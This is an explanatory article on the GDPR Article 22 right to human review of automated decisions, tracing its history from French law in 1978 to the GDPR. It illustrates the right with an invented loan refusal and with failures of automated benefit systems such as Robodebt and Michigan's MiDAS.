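# The right to human intervention in automated decisions

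## What the right to human intervention is

The right to human intervention in European data protection law lets a person who has received an important decision from a machine ask for a human to review it, listen to the person's side and, if the case calls for it, change the result. Its main legal basis is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's principal law on personal data (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but Kanellopoulou-Botti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Human Intervention*, trace the idea to a similar provision in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive.

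An invented case shows how the right works. Marta applies online for a loan to replace her car. The lender's software calculates a score from her answers and her credit agency record, then refuses the application within seconds, before anyone at the lender has looked at it. The score is low partly because the agency's record includes an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name.

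In legal terms, the refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software produces, whether by fixed rules, a statistical score or a learned model. It is solely automated because no human took a meaningful part in it. This would still be true if an employee had merely passed the refusal on to Marta. Calculating her score is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, here whether she will repay. The lender is the controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use personal data and is therefore responsible for the decision. The credit agency is also a controller, for its own records. Marta is the "data subject", the GDPR's term for the person the data is about.

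### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Article 22(1) gives Marta "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). The two main conditions are that no human makes the decision and that its consequences are serious, but lawyers dispute exactly what meets each condition.

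A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, a guide for people who have to apply the GDPR, gives as examples the termination of a contract and the denial of a social benefit or of citizenship. A refused loan is less obvious, since Marta has the same legal rights after the refusal as before it. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the prevailing view is that refusing to conclude a contract has no legal effect in itself. Her case instead meets the other half of the condition, because the refusal affects her in a similarly significant way. According to the same commentary, Article 22 covers only adverse decisions, so it would not apply if the software had granted everything she asked for.

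Regulators and some scholars disagree about what kind of rule this is. The Article 29 Working Party, the body through which Europe's data protection regulators coordinated before the GDPR applied, read the first paragraph as a prohibition, so the lender may not decide this way unless an exception applies, whether or not Marta objects. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave and others, whose view PANELFIT summarises, argue that the person has to invoke the rule, because the text refers to a right and appears in the chapter on data subjects' rights. The commentary sides with the regulators on practical grounds, since companies could otherwise count on people not knowing about the right or not enforcing it. Marta's case supports that reading, because she learns of the decision only after the software has made it, which is late to start exercising a right not to be subject to it.

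Under the second paragraph, the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if an EU or national law authorises it and also provides suitable protection, or if the person has given explicit consent. Marta's lender would probably rely on the contract, or on a consent box in the application form. If none of these exceptions applies, the lender may not leave the refusal to its software.

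The right to human intervention appears only in the third paragraph, as a condition for using two of those exceptions. A controller that relies on contract or consent must take suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express a point of view, and contest the decision.

"On the part of the controller" means that the reviewer acts for the lender, so Article 22 does not give Marta a neutral outsider. The minimum does not extend to decisions that a statute authorises, for instance in tax administration. The statute itself has to supply suitable safeguards, which need not take the same form. This is probably why Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, covers all three exceptions together and tells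 readers only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

Human intervention means that a person acting for the controller re-examines an automated decision and can change it. Article 22 provides for review on request, which happens after the decision and only if the affected person asks. Review before effect is a human check made before the decision affects anyone. If an employee of the lender had properly examined Marta's file before the refusal went out, with the power to change the result, the decision would not have been solely automated, and she could not have demanded a review under Article 22. Both kinds of review differ from human oversight, the wider duty to let people monitor, correct or stop a system whether or not anyone complains. The EU's AI Act imposes that duty separately for high-risk systems.

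The fourth paragraph adds a limit for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical convictions, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. An automated decision may be based on such data only with suitable safeguards, and only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Debts are not on the list, but if the lender's software also read Marta's bank statements and lowered her score because of payments to a clinic, the contract exception alone would no longer be enough.

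### What Recital 71 adds

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons. A recital guides the interpretation of the articles but is not binding by itself. Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, settles most doubts about whether the rule covers Marta's case, because its first example of a significant decision is the "automatic refusal of an online credit application". Its other example is online recruitment without human intervention.

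The recital goes further than the article in some respects. Its safeguards include specific information for the person and an explanation of the decision, but the legislators left the explanation out of Article 22(3). People have argued ever since about whether Marta can demand one. According to the recital, solely automated decisions of this kind should also not concern a child, a limit that is not in the article.

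Under the recital, controllers should also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the factors that make personal data inaccurate, keep the risk of error low and prevent discriminatory effects. The lender should do all of this before any applicant complains. With better matching of names and birth dates, Marta might never have needed a reviewer.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states were more cautious, at least in the spring. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, presents a compromise draft that keeps the prohibition but would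 make the contract exception easier to use. The draft clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have taken it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament also has a position, which it plans to reach in February 2027. Until the institutions agree on a new text, the 2016 wording remains the law.

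### The loan case, step by step

The lender's duties begin before the refusal. When Marta fills in the form, the lender must tell her that it uses automated decision-making, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain how the processing could affect her. It must also tell her within a month which credit agency supplied data about her.

Marta's application is then rejected by the software. According to the commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the GDPR imposes no general duty to state reasons, so the lender does not have to include any with the refusal. If it gives none, Marta has to seek an explanation herself. She can ask the lender for a copy of her data, for any available information on where the data came from, and again for the logic of the decision. In the copy, she finds a debt she has never heard of.

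She then asks the lender to have a person review the refusal. She contests the decision, explains that the debt is not hers and attaches what proof she has. The lender must deal with the request free of charge, unless it is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and must tell her within one month what it has done. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests, if it tells her why. Article 22 does not suspend the refusal in the meantime, so a person who needs a car for work could wait three months for an answer.

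Marta should also write to the credit agency, because a reviewer at the lender can only change that lender's decision, and the next lender's software may refuse her for the same reason if the agency's data stays wrong. The agency must correct inaccurate data without undue delay. While it checks the disputed entry, she can have it restrict the entry's use, which means it may only store the entry, with a few exceptions. After correcting the entry, the agency must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the debt, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

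An employee at the lender now opens the file. According to the commentary, the employee must actually consider what Marta has written, and giving her a menu of pre-formulated statements to choose from would not be enough. The employee must also reassess the case on its merits, which here means comparing the debtor's details with Marta's, removing the debt and judging the application afresh.

The employee then makes a new decision, which may be another refusal, for example if Marta's income is too low for the loan even without the debt. Contesting a decision does not cancel it. If the lender does not act on her request, it must tell her why within a month and inform her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

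The regulator is the data protection authority, the independent national body that enforces the GDPR. Marta can complain to the authority where she lives, where she works or where she thinks the breach happened. Her complaint concerns whether the lender complied with the GDPR, for example whether anybody really reviewed her case, not whether she deserves the loan. If the authority gives her no news of the complaint within three months, she can take it to court. The national authorities work together in the European Data Protection Board, which consists of their heads and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board issues guidelines, including on decisions based on profiling, and settles disputes between authorities.

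She can also sue the lender directly, in the country where it is established or the one where she lives, and claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR has harmed her. A national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds courts in every member state. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, for example, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision when it plays a determining role in what the lender decides.

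As a borrower, Marta has a second route. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, as the European Parliament summarises it, a consumer should have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves automated processing". The wording omits "solely", so the right still applies when an employee takes part in the assessment. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, lists its three components as a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance for the consumer to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and its outcome. This makes the explanation part of the right, whereas the GDPR's legislators left it in a recital. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives 20 November 2026 as the starting date, but a directive works through national laws, so what Marta can claim depends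 on her own country's law.

### Catching errors and giving the person influence

One reason to involve a human is that machines get cases wrong. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the rule's practical aim as preventing incorrect or discriminatory results. Marta's refusal was a false positive, meaning that the system wrongly flagged a sound applicant as a bad risk. The right works as a way of catching errors if reviewers find and reverse such cases while leaving correct refusals alone. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily even against other evidence, can prevent this. A reviewer with this bias might see two different birth dates in Marta's file and still trust the score.

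The right is also meant to give the person influence over the outcome. Kanellopoulou-Botti and colleagues think it reflects a fear that important automated decisions turn people into instruments. They add that an applicant cannot bring in qualities that the system has no way to measure. Suppose the debt really had been Marta's. She ran it up when her employer went bankrupt, and last week she signed a contract for a permanent job. Her record is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. She needs someone who can consider a fact that the form had no field for, and she has influence only if something she tells that person could change the result.

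A review can perform one function without the other. The credit agency might discover the mix-up in a routine audit and the lender might recalculate the score without hearing from Marta. Or a reviewer might listen to her patiently and still reach the wrong conclusion. The functions can also conflict, because a reviewer who is open to persuasion can be persuaded by bad reasons as well as good ones. Kanellopoulou-Botti and colleagues point out that automated hiring should, at least in theory, prevent favouritism and nepotism. A lender that gives its reviewers wide discretion allows them to consider Marta's new job contract, but also to favour an applicant whose cousin works at the branch.

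## Why European law distrusts decisions that no person has checked

In 1978, French legislators wrote the first rule restricting decisions that no person has checked. For decades afterwards, the official reasons for such rules were that people would otherwise lose influence over decisions about them, and that officials would avoid responsibility by blaming the computer. Error and discrimination became official reasons only in Recital 71 of the GDPR. A lender that proved its software more accurate than its staff would therefore address the newest concern but not the two older ones.

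### France: a scandal about files, a rule about decisions

In early 1974 the French public learned of SAFARI, a government project to use a single identifier for each citizen across all public files. According to Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, the secrecy around the project did not reassure the public, and a headline in *Le Monde* played on its name by calling it a hunt for the French. The prime minister forbade government departments to link any more files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

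The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for people whose freedoms computers had already harmed, but found few. For example, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use automated files. It recommended acting anyway, because computing was spreading and most safeguards would take time to work.

They also saw a limit in automation itself, because computerising an activity means running it according to a model, and the model is fully fair only if it can deal with every case. A lending model that cannot account for Marta's new job contract fails that test even if all its data are correct.

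They also worried that computer models could shift power from officials to the specialists who built them. Planners had begun to use such models to forecast how a transport network or a river basin would respond to a decision. The official in charge usually cannot examine how a model works, and has only common sense with which to question results that look scientific. The commission advised decision-makers to treat a model as one tool among several and never to rely on its conclusions alone.

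A law France adopted in January 1978 contains a similar test for decisions about individuals. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reproduces it in English translation. Courts could not base a decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private organisations could not base such a decision *solely* on it. A bank manager could therefore consider a profile before making his own decision, but a judge could not rely on one at all. Another article gave everyone the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind an automated result used against them. In the version the Sénat adopted, the law opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty.

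The government's 1976 draft covered only courts and public administration, and parliament added private decisions. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the reasoning to a 1977 Senate report. The report's drafters had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States. They worried that decisions would lose their "humane character" and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law.

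The drafters also conceded that human decisions are fallible, so the ban did not depend on a belief that people judge better than machines. It was not a response to anything that had happened in France. Djeffal admires the law's foresight in addressing future technology. But because nobody could check the rule against working systems, the drafters had to guess which features of automated decisions would cause trouble.

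### The two memoranda from Brussels

Other legislators were slow to follow. The early German data protection laws did not cover automated decisions, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection. Portugal adopted a similar provision in 1991 and Spain in 1992. By then the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, was already working on a directive for all member states.

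The European Commission's *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990) contained the first draft of the rule. It closely followed the French wording, giving people a right not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct and had an automated profile as its "sole basis". The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum, which Bygrave quotes, that the rule protected a person's interest in taking part in important decisions. Powerful institutions were building extensive profiles. If they made decisions from someone's "data shadow" alone, the person would lose "the capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions".

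A data shadow is the set of records an institution holds about someone, as distinct from the person who could walk in and talk. The Commission's complaint applies even when the records are accurate, as they would be if the unpaid debt really were Marta's.

Bygrave adds that the problem was growing because organisations could now draw on each other's databases and decide without any input from the applicant. Previously, they had mostly collected data from the applicant for the decision at hand. He also reads into the memoranda a fear that organisations would trust a person's data image over the person's own account of who they are, although such images are thin and often misleading.

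After the European Parliament proposed changes, the Commission rewrote the draft and gave a different justification. The European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) argues that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The Commission said that this "may become a major problem in future", which suggests that it did not yet see a major problem.

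If officials tend to defer to the machine, as this justification assumes, adding an official to the process may change very little. The Commission addressed this problem by describing the forbidden conduct as "the strict application by the user of the results produced by the system". An employer would break the rule by rejecting a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test, or by using such software to rank applicants by a personality test alone. Having a member of staff sign the letters would presumably not excuse the employer. But the Commission offered no evidence on how often people defer to machines, which psychologists have since studied in experiments on automation bias.

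The 1992 draft was also narrower than its justification. It covered only adverse decisions, so using a computer to choose who receives a sales brochure did not count. The processing had to compare the person with a standard profile considered good or bad. The Commission excluded a cash machine's refusal to pay out when a customer has exceeded a credit limit, because this does not involve assessing the customer's personality.

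Parliament had wanted to allow such decisions whenever the person consented or the two sides had a contract. The European Commission refused, arguing that a job-seeker does not deal with an employer on equal terms, so neither consent nor the hope of a contract is a sufficient safeguard. The Commission did accept decisions made under a contract or while entering into one, if the person got what they had asked for or suitable measures protected their interests.

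Its example was close to Marta's case. A lender could approve loans on the score alone. If the score was negative, the lender could protect the applicant by delaying its final answer until after a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. Marta would then have had a review before the decision took effect, without having to ask for it. The Commission also proposed requiring more human judgment the more dangerous a fully computerised decision would be for the person. Neither idea is in the text that lawmakers adopted.

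### Article 15 of the 1995 Directive

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to give everyone a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal effects for a person or significantly affected them. The decisions also had to be based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

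A directive lets national parliaments choose the legal technique. Bygrave reports that Belgium enacted a prohibition, whereas Norway, which also implemented the Directive, gave people a right that they had to exercise themselves. Both readings in the present dispute about Article 22 were therefore already law somewhere in Europe before 2000.

For decisions connected with a contract, Article 15 required either that the controller grant the person's request or that "suitable measures" protect the person. The article did not guarantee a human reviewer, and its only example of a measure was an arrangement that let people put their point of view. Bygrave inferred that somebody responsible for the decision must receive that view and take it into account before the decision becomes final. But he thought that even a successful objection would only oblige the controller to re-examine critically the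 criteria behind the decision, after which it could keep them.

The article seems to have been rarely used. FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, looked for court decisions on it and found none. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any of its several conditions was not met, and each condition was unclear.

Bygrave's example of a pension shows how hard the article was to apply. Suppose software refuses someone a retirement pension because of the level of their income and assets. A Norwegian law reform committee thought that such a decision did not evaluate "personal aspects". Bygrave saw solid grounds for the opposite view, since income and assets together form a rudimentary profile and give some indication of creditworthiness. A claimant would have had to win that argument before anyone considered the refusal itself.

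Fully automated decisions also seemed far from widespread in 2000, by Bygrave's own account, so there was less to object to. They later spread, but in 2017 Selbst and Powles could still write in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that very little authoritative guidance existed on how to interpret the Directive's provisions. The lack of case law therefore tells us little about whether people minded being judged by machines, since it could equally mean that hardly anyone could use the right or had occasion to.

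Bygrave still wanted to keep the principle and called for data protection laws around the world to include it. He valued it as a signal to companies about roughly where automated profiling should stop, and he expected it to matter more as profiling spread.

### What the GDPR's drafters changed

While replacing the Directive, the EU institutions argued mostly about profiling. The Commission built the new rule around it in its 2012 proposal. Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge, wanted to extend the rules on automated decisions to profiling in general. A critic on CR-online, a German computer law site, asked whether targeted marketing needs the same rules as credit scoring, and whether the EU must protect people from advertisements for cancer drugs as it protects them from a refused loan.

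According to Djeffal, the European Parliament wanted to go much further than the Commission. Its 2014 version gave people a general right to object to profiling. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment, with an explanation of the decision. The word "predominantly" would have made a large difference, because a lender whose employee glanced at the score and approved the refusal might escape a rule about solely automated decisions but would have struggled to comply with Parliament's version.

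The compromise with the member states dropped that word and returned to decisions. The result differs from Article 15 in several respects:

| | Article 15 of the Directive (1995) | Article 22 of the GDPR (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Member states had to create the right | Applies directly |
| Processing covered | Automated evaluation of "certain personal aspects" | Automated processing, "including profiling" |
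| Consent | No exception | Exception, if consent is explicit |
| Safeguards for decisions based on a contract | "Suitable measures", unless the controller granted the request | Always at least human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a chance to contest |
| Sensitive data | No special limit in the article | Special limit in the fourth paragraph |

The change on consent is the most surprising. In 1992 the Commission rejected consent because job-seekers are in too weak a position to refuse it. Twenty years later the Commission itself proposed consent as an exception, which is now law, although job-seekers have no more power than before. Under the GDPR, however, someone who clicks "I agree" because the form offers no other way to apply can at least demand that a human look at the result. The right to human intervention therefore provides some of the protection that the Commission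 once sought by rejecting consent.

The Commission's tone had also changed. In 1990 it wrote about powerful institutions and people without influence. By 2012, as Djeffal shows, it also wanted to promote a common market. It did not want to hold up useful services or have citizens avoid existing ones for fear of constant monitoring. He describes the development as a move from a general ban, based on future scenarios, to a rule that separates lawful from unlawful uses of the technology.

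Under Recital 71, controllers should guard against error and discrimination. The passage that PANELFIT quotes lists grounds of discrimination, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The passages in which the Commission justified the rule in 1990 and 1992 contain nothing like this.

Earlier authors had also thought about mistakes. The French commission of 1975 wanted organisations to keep their data so that people could check whether a computer's result rested on false, incomplete or slanted information. In a 1995 essay that Bygrave cites, he and a co-author gave mistaken judgments by machines as one reason for wanting human decisions, but ranked it below personal integrity and, ultimately, human dignity. In 2016, legislators for the first time named error in the reasons for this particular rule.

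Even in the recital, the duties concern the controller's statistics, data and security, and the recital does not present human review as the means of fulfilling them. The people who designed the rule mainly wanted someone to take responsibility and listen, and they never asked whether that person would be good at finding mistakes. It is natural to see the reviewer as someone who catches errors today, particularly after the public scandals over wrong automated decisions.

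### Is the distrust distinctively European?

Selbst and Powles write that automated decisions without human intervention or understanding "would seem to flout European ideas of autonomy and personhood". They cite Meg Leta Jones, whose article *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017) compares the history of data protection law in Europe and the United States. Jones finds that European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because its makers saw computers as fair and objective. The 1992 memorandum shows that this apparent objectivity worried the Commission.

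The diplomatic record supports Jones. In 2000 the EU and the United States concluded the Safe Harbor agreement, which set conditions for sending personal data from Europe to America. Europe's data protection regulators had asked for the agreement to include the principle behind Article 15, but Bygrave did not find it in the text. He also noted that Canada's new private-sector privacy act and the Australian bill of the same year had no specific provision of this kind.

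But the evidence for the European side of the contrast is weaker than it looks. Germany's constitution begins with human dignity, yet the data protection law of the state of Hesse, one of the earliest, did not mention automated decisions. Very few countries had a rule on them before the Directive, and Djeffal mentions reports that the member states' governments disagreed over whether the Directive should contain one. Most European countries therefore have the rule because the Directive required it. Even the regulators who raised it in the Safe Harbor talks classed it as an additional principle for specific types of processing, not as a basic principle of data protection.

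The worry also extended beyond Europe. The French senators took their alarming example from America, and American courts' use of software to predict reoffending later started much of the modern debate about algorithms. In 1997 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, published a code of practice under which decisions about a worker should not be based solely on automated processing of that worker's data. Djeffal's collection of national laws on the subject includes laws from Morocco, Senegal and Uruguay. The updated Convention 108, which countries outside Europe can join, puts the Commission's 1990 argument into a treaty by giving people a right not to be subject to a significant automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

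Jones's contrast therefore holds for legislation better than for attitudes. Europe was unusual in turning the worry into a general right that covers banks and employers as well as the state. A French law that the Commission took as its model, and a directive that then bound every member state, explain this better than a shared European culture of dignity does, since few European countries had thought of such a right on their own.

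### Dignity, and the clerk with a rulebook

Dignity could still justify the rule, even if it doesn't explain where the rule came from. In the 1950s, Günter Dürig proposed a formula that is well known among German constitutional lawyers: degrading a particular person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates human dignity.

Marta's refusal seems to fit. The software treats her according to how past borrowers with similar figures repaid. Anyone else with the same figures would have received the same answer, so she is replaceable, and nobody has considered her in particular. Bygrave argues that being judged by a machine can in itself insult a person's integrity and dignity, at least where the person had no reason to expect it, which would mean that even a correct refusal can wrong her.

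The objection that automated decisions treat people as replaceable also applies to much of ordinary government, including most tax and welfare administration. Public offices worked this way long before they had computers. A clerk who refuses a pension because the applicant's income is above the limit would give the same answer to anyone with that income. We also tend to want clerks to behave this way, because discretion leaves room for favouritism.

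One answer is to limit the argument to judgments of character. The French law of 1978 covered only decisions that appraised human conduct, and the Commission exempted the cash machine for a similar reason. Comparing an income with a limit does not judge the applicant's character, whereas predicting that Marta will not repay comes closer to doing so. This answer works for the pension clerk, but not for a bank clerk who adds up points for age, job and address on a printed form, because that clerk also judges Marta's reliability by formula. The narrower argument also fits the 1978 law better than current law, because the GDPR no longer expressly requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects, although some commentators read that requirement back into it.

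A better answer is that the law also provides a check on the clerk's decisions. Bygrave points out that Article 15 resembles administrative law, which in many countries already gives people broad rights of appeal against public bodies, so he expected the article to make more difference in the private sector. A citizen who gets a mechanical answer from the pension office can appeal to someone who has to deal with the objection. Marta had no such appeal against a bank. On this view, the right to human intervention lets people demand from companies what they could often already demand from the state, and the comparison with bureaucracy supports the right.

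But this answer moves the wrong from the calculation itself to Marta's inability to make anyone answer for the result. The law fits this version much better. If being judged by a machine were degrading in itself, a favourable judgment would degrade people too. Bygrave gives the example of an applicant who gets a job because of a psychometric test but still finds the test demeaning, and Article 15 would apparently have allowed the employer to decide that way. Article 22 also lets people agree to automated decisions in advance, which would be odd if the treatment itself were an affront. Both rules make sense if what matters is having someone to turn to when the decision goes against you.

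Selbst and Powles also give a practical reason for caution about dignity. They value explanations both for what they allow a person to do and as part of respecting the person's autonomy. But they warn that autonomy is too vague a standard to prevail over concrete interests such as trade secrets, and that people will disagree about how much explanation respect requires. Dignity has the same weakness as a standard for human review. A court would struggle to decide whether a lender had treated Marta as a person, but it can find out whether the employee who opened her file read her letter and had the power to change the result.

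## How unchecked automated decisions go wrong

Automated decisions about people go wrong for four main reasons. The data may be false, incomplete or about somebody else. The rule the software applies may be wrong. A prediction that holds for a group may not fit the particular person. Past data or the variables the designers chose may introduce bias. An employee who checks a single file is likely to notice some of these errors but very unlikely to notice others.

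Official reviews and court records document such errors in four benefit systems, in the United Kingdom, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. Only the Dutch system operated under EU law at the time, so the other three illustrate how errors arise but not how well Article 22 corrects them.

### Wrong or mismatched data

The error behind Marta's refusal is easy to spot, because anyone who compared the two birth dates could see that the debt was not hers. Errors are harder to spot when every record is accurate but some are missing, because the reviewer has to know what the data leave out.

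HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, and some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC had its list of claimants compared with airline passenger data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to pick out people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries on this basis and stopped the payments immediately. By April 2026 it had cleared 59% of the claimants and judged 38% ineligible, with 3% of the cases still open, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

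Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data included people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. So did people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* reports that one mother, Eve Craven, lost her payments after a five-day trip to New York.

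HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for each claimant in the payroll tax records, because someone still earning a wage in the UK has probably not emigrated. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC wrote to anyone or stopped any money. In 2025 the experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It considered the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped. When HMRC brought back a simplified version in late October, the check cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of the total.

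A person with the right second record could therefore have caught thousands of these errors one file at a time. Other faults were visible only across many files. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the 2025 data went back five years. This was unplanned, and HMRC did not notice at first because the proportion of matches stayed about the same. The longer search period put some parents under suspicion for an absence that ended before their child was born. An employee checking one of these files could notice that the absence ended before the birth, but could not tell from that file alone that the search period had changed.

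An HMRC director, Jonathan Athow, told members of parliament that the pilot had probably looked at only 140 cases in Northern Ireland, which may have been too few to reveal the problem there, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026).

The 59% may be higher or lower than the true share of parents wrongly suspended. HMRC ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so the 38% may include eligible parents who never sent their evidence. But from the autumn HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some of the people HMRC cleared may really have left.

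HMRC also told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments manually. If that is right, staff repeated errors in the data thousands of times, mostly because they had nothing else to check each match against.

### A wrong rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, could produce wrong results even when its income data was accurate. The government took a person's income from the tax office, averaged it over the fortnights of a period, and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight when claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the person appeared to have claimed too much.

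In a hypothetical case, Daniel has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, so he claims benefits and correctly reports an income of zero. He then finds a job at A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. The system spreads this evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. For each of the 13 fortnights when he claimed benefits, it compares that A$1,000 with the zero he reported, and it calculates that he failed to declare A$13,000 in total. Daniel's reports and the tax office's total are both correct, but the averaging has assigned half of his wages to fortnights when he earned nothing.

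The rule works only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A judge found that the problem with averaging should have been obvious to the senior officials and ministers responsible, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021).

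Recipients had to explain the discrepancy. If they did not, the government treated the difference as a debt and could take it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that lacked a proper legal basis, so some of the people may still have been overpaid. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, after a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

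A person could easily spot the error in Daniel's case by looking at his payslips. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt in numerous decisions, but the government kept using it. People who reached the tribunal could have their own debts corrected, while the same calculation continued for everybody else. When the rule itself is at fault, reviewing individual cases on request doesn't fix it unless someone with authority over the rule collects the results and acts on them.

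Automation greatly increased the number of people affected. The government wanted to raise as many debts in a week as the department had usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The inquiry singled out the decision to remove human intervention as a key factor. A clerk averaging incomes by hand might have followed the same bad instruction, but would have processed far fewer files before the first tribunal decisions.

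### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Michigan is a rare case where automated findings can be compared with findings in which staff took part. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system used fixed "logic trees", a series of programmed if-then steps, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020).

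When MiDAS detected a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's wage report, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they received it online and 14 if they received it by post. If no reply came in time, the system recorded that the claimant had intentionally deceived the agency. It did the same when a claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she stated that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake. MiDAS then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could later seize tax refunds and wages.

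Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it. In May 2015 the agency, using MiDAS, found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted sometimes deleting the agency's emails, as someone who no longer claims benefits might. An earlier version of the questionnaire had warned people that the agency would treat silence as fraud, but the new one did not.

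Reports on MiDAS often give its error rate as 93%. This figure comes from a 2016 review in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*). The 22,427 findings were less than half of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

The agency finished a larger review in August 2017, which gives a better comparison of cases with and without an investigator. It reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved alone, and 44% in the 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

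Findings that involved an investigator therefore failed about half as often, but investigators may not account for the whole difference. Cases were not assigned at random, and those that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start. In most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They might still have had to repay it, but they would not have owed a penalty of up to four times that amount.

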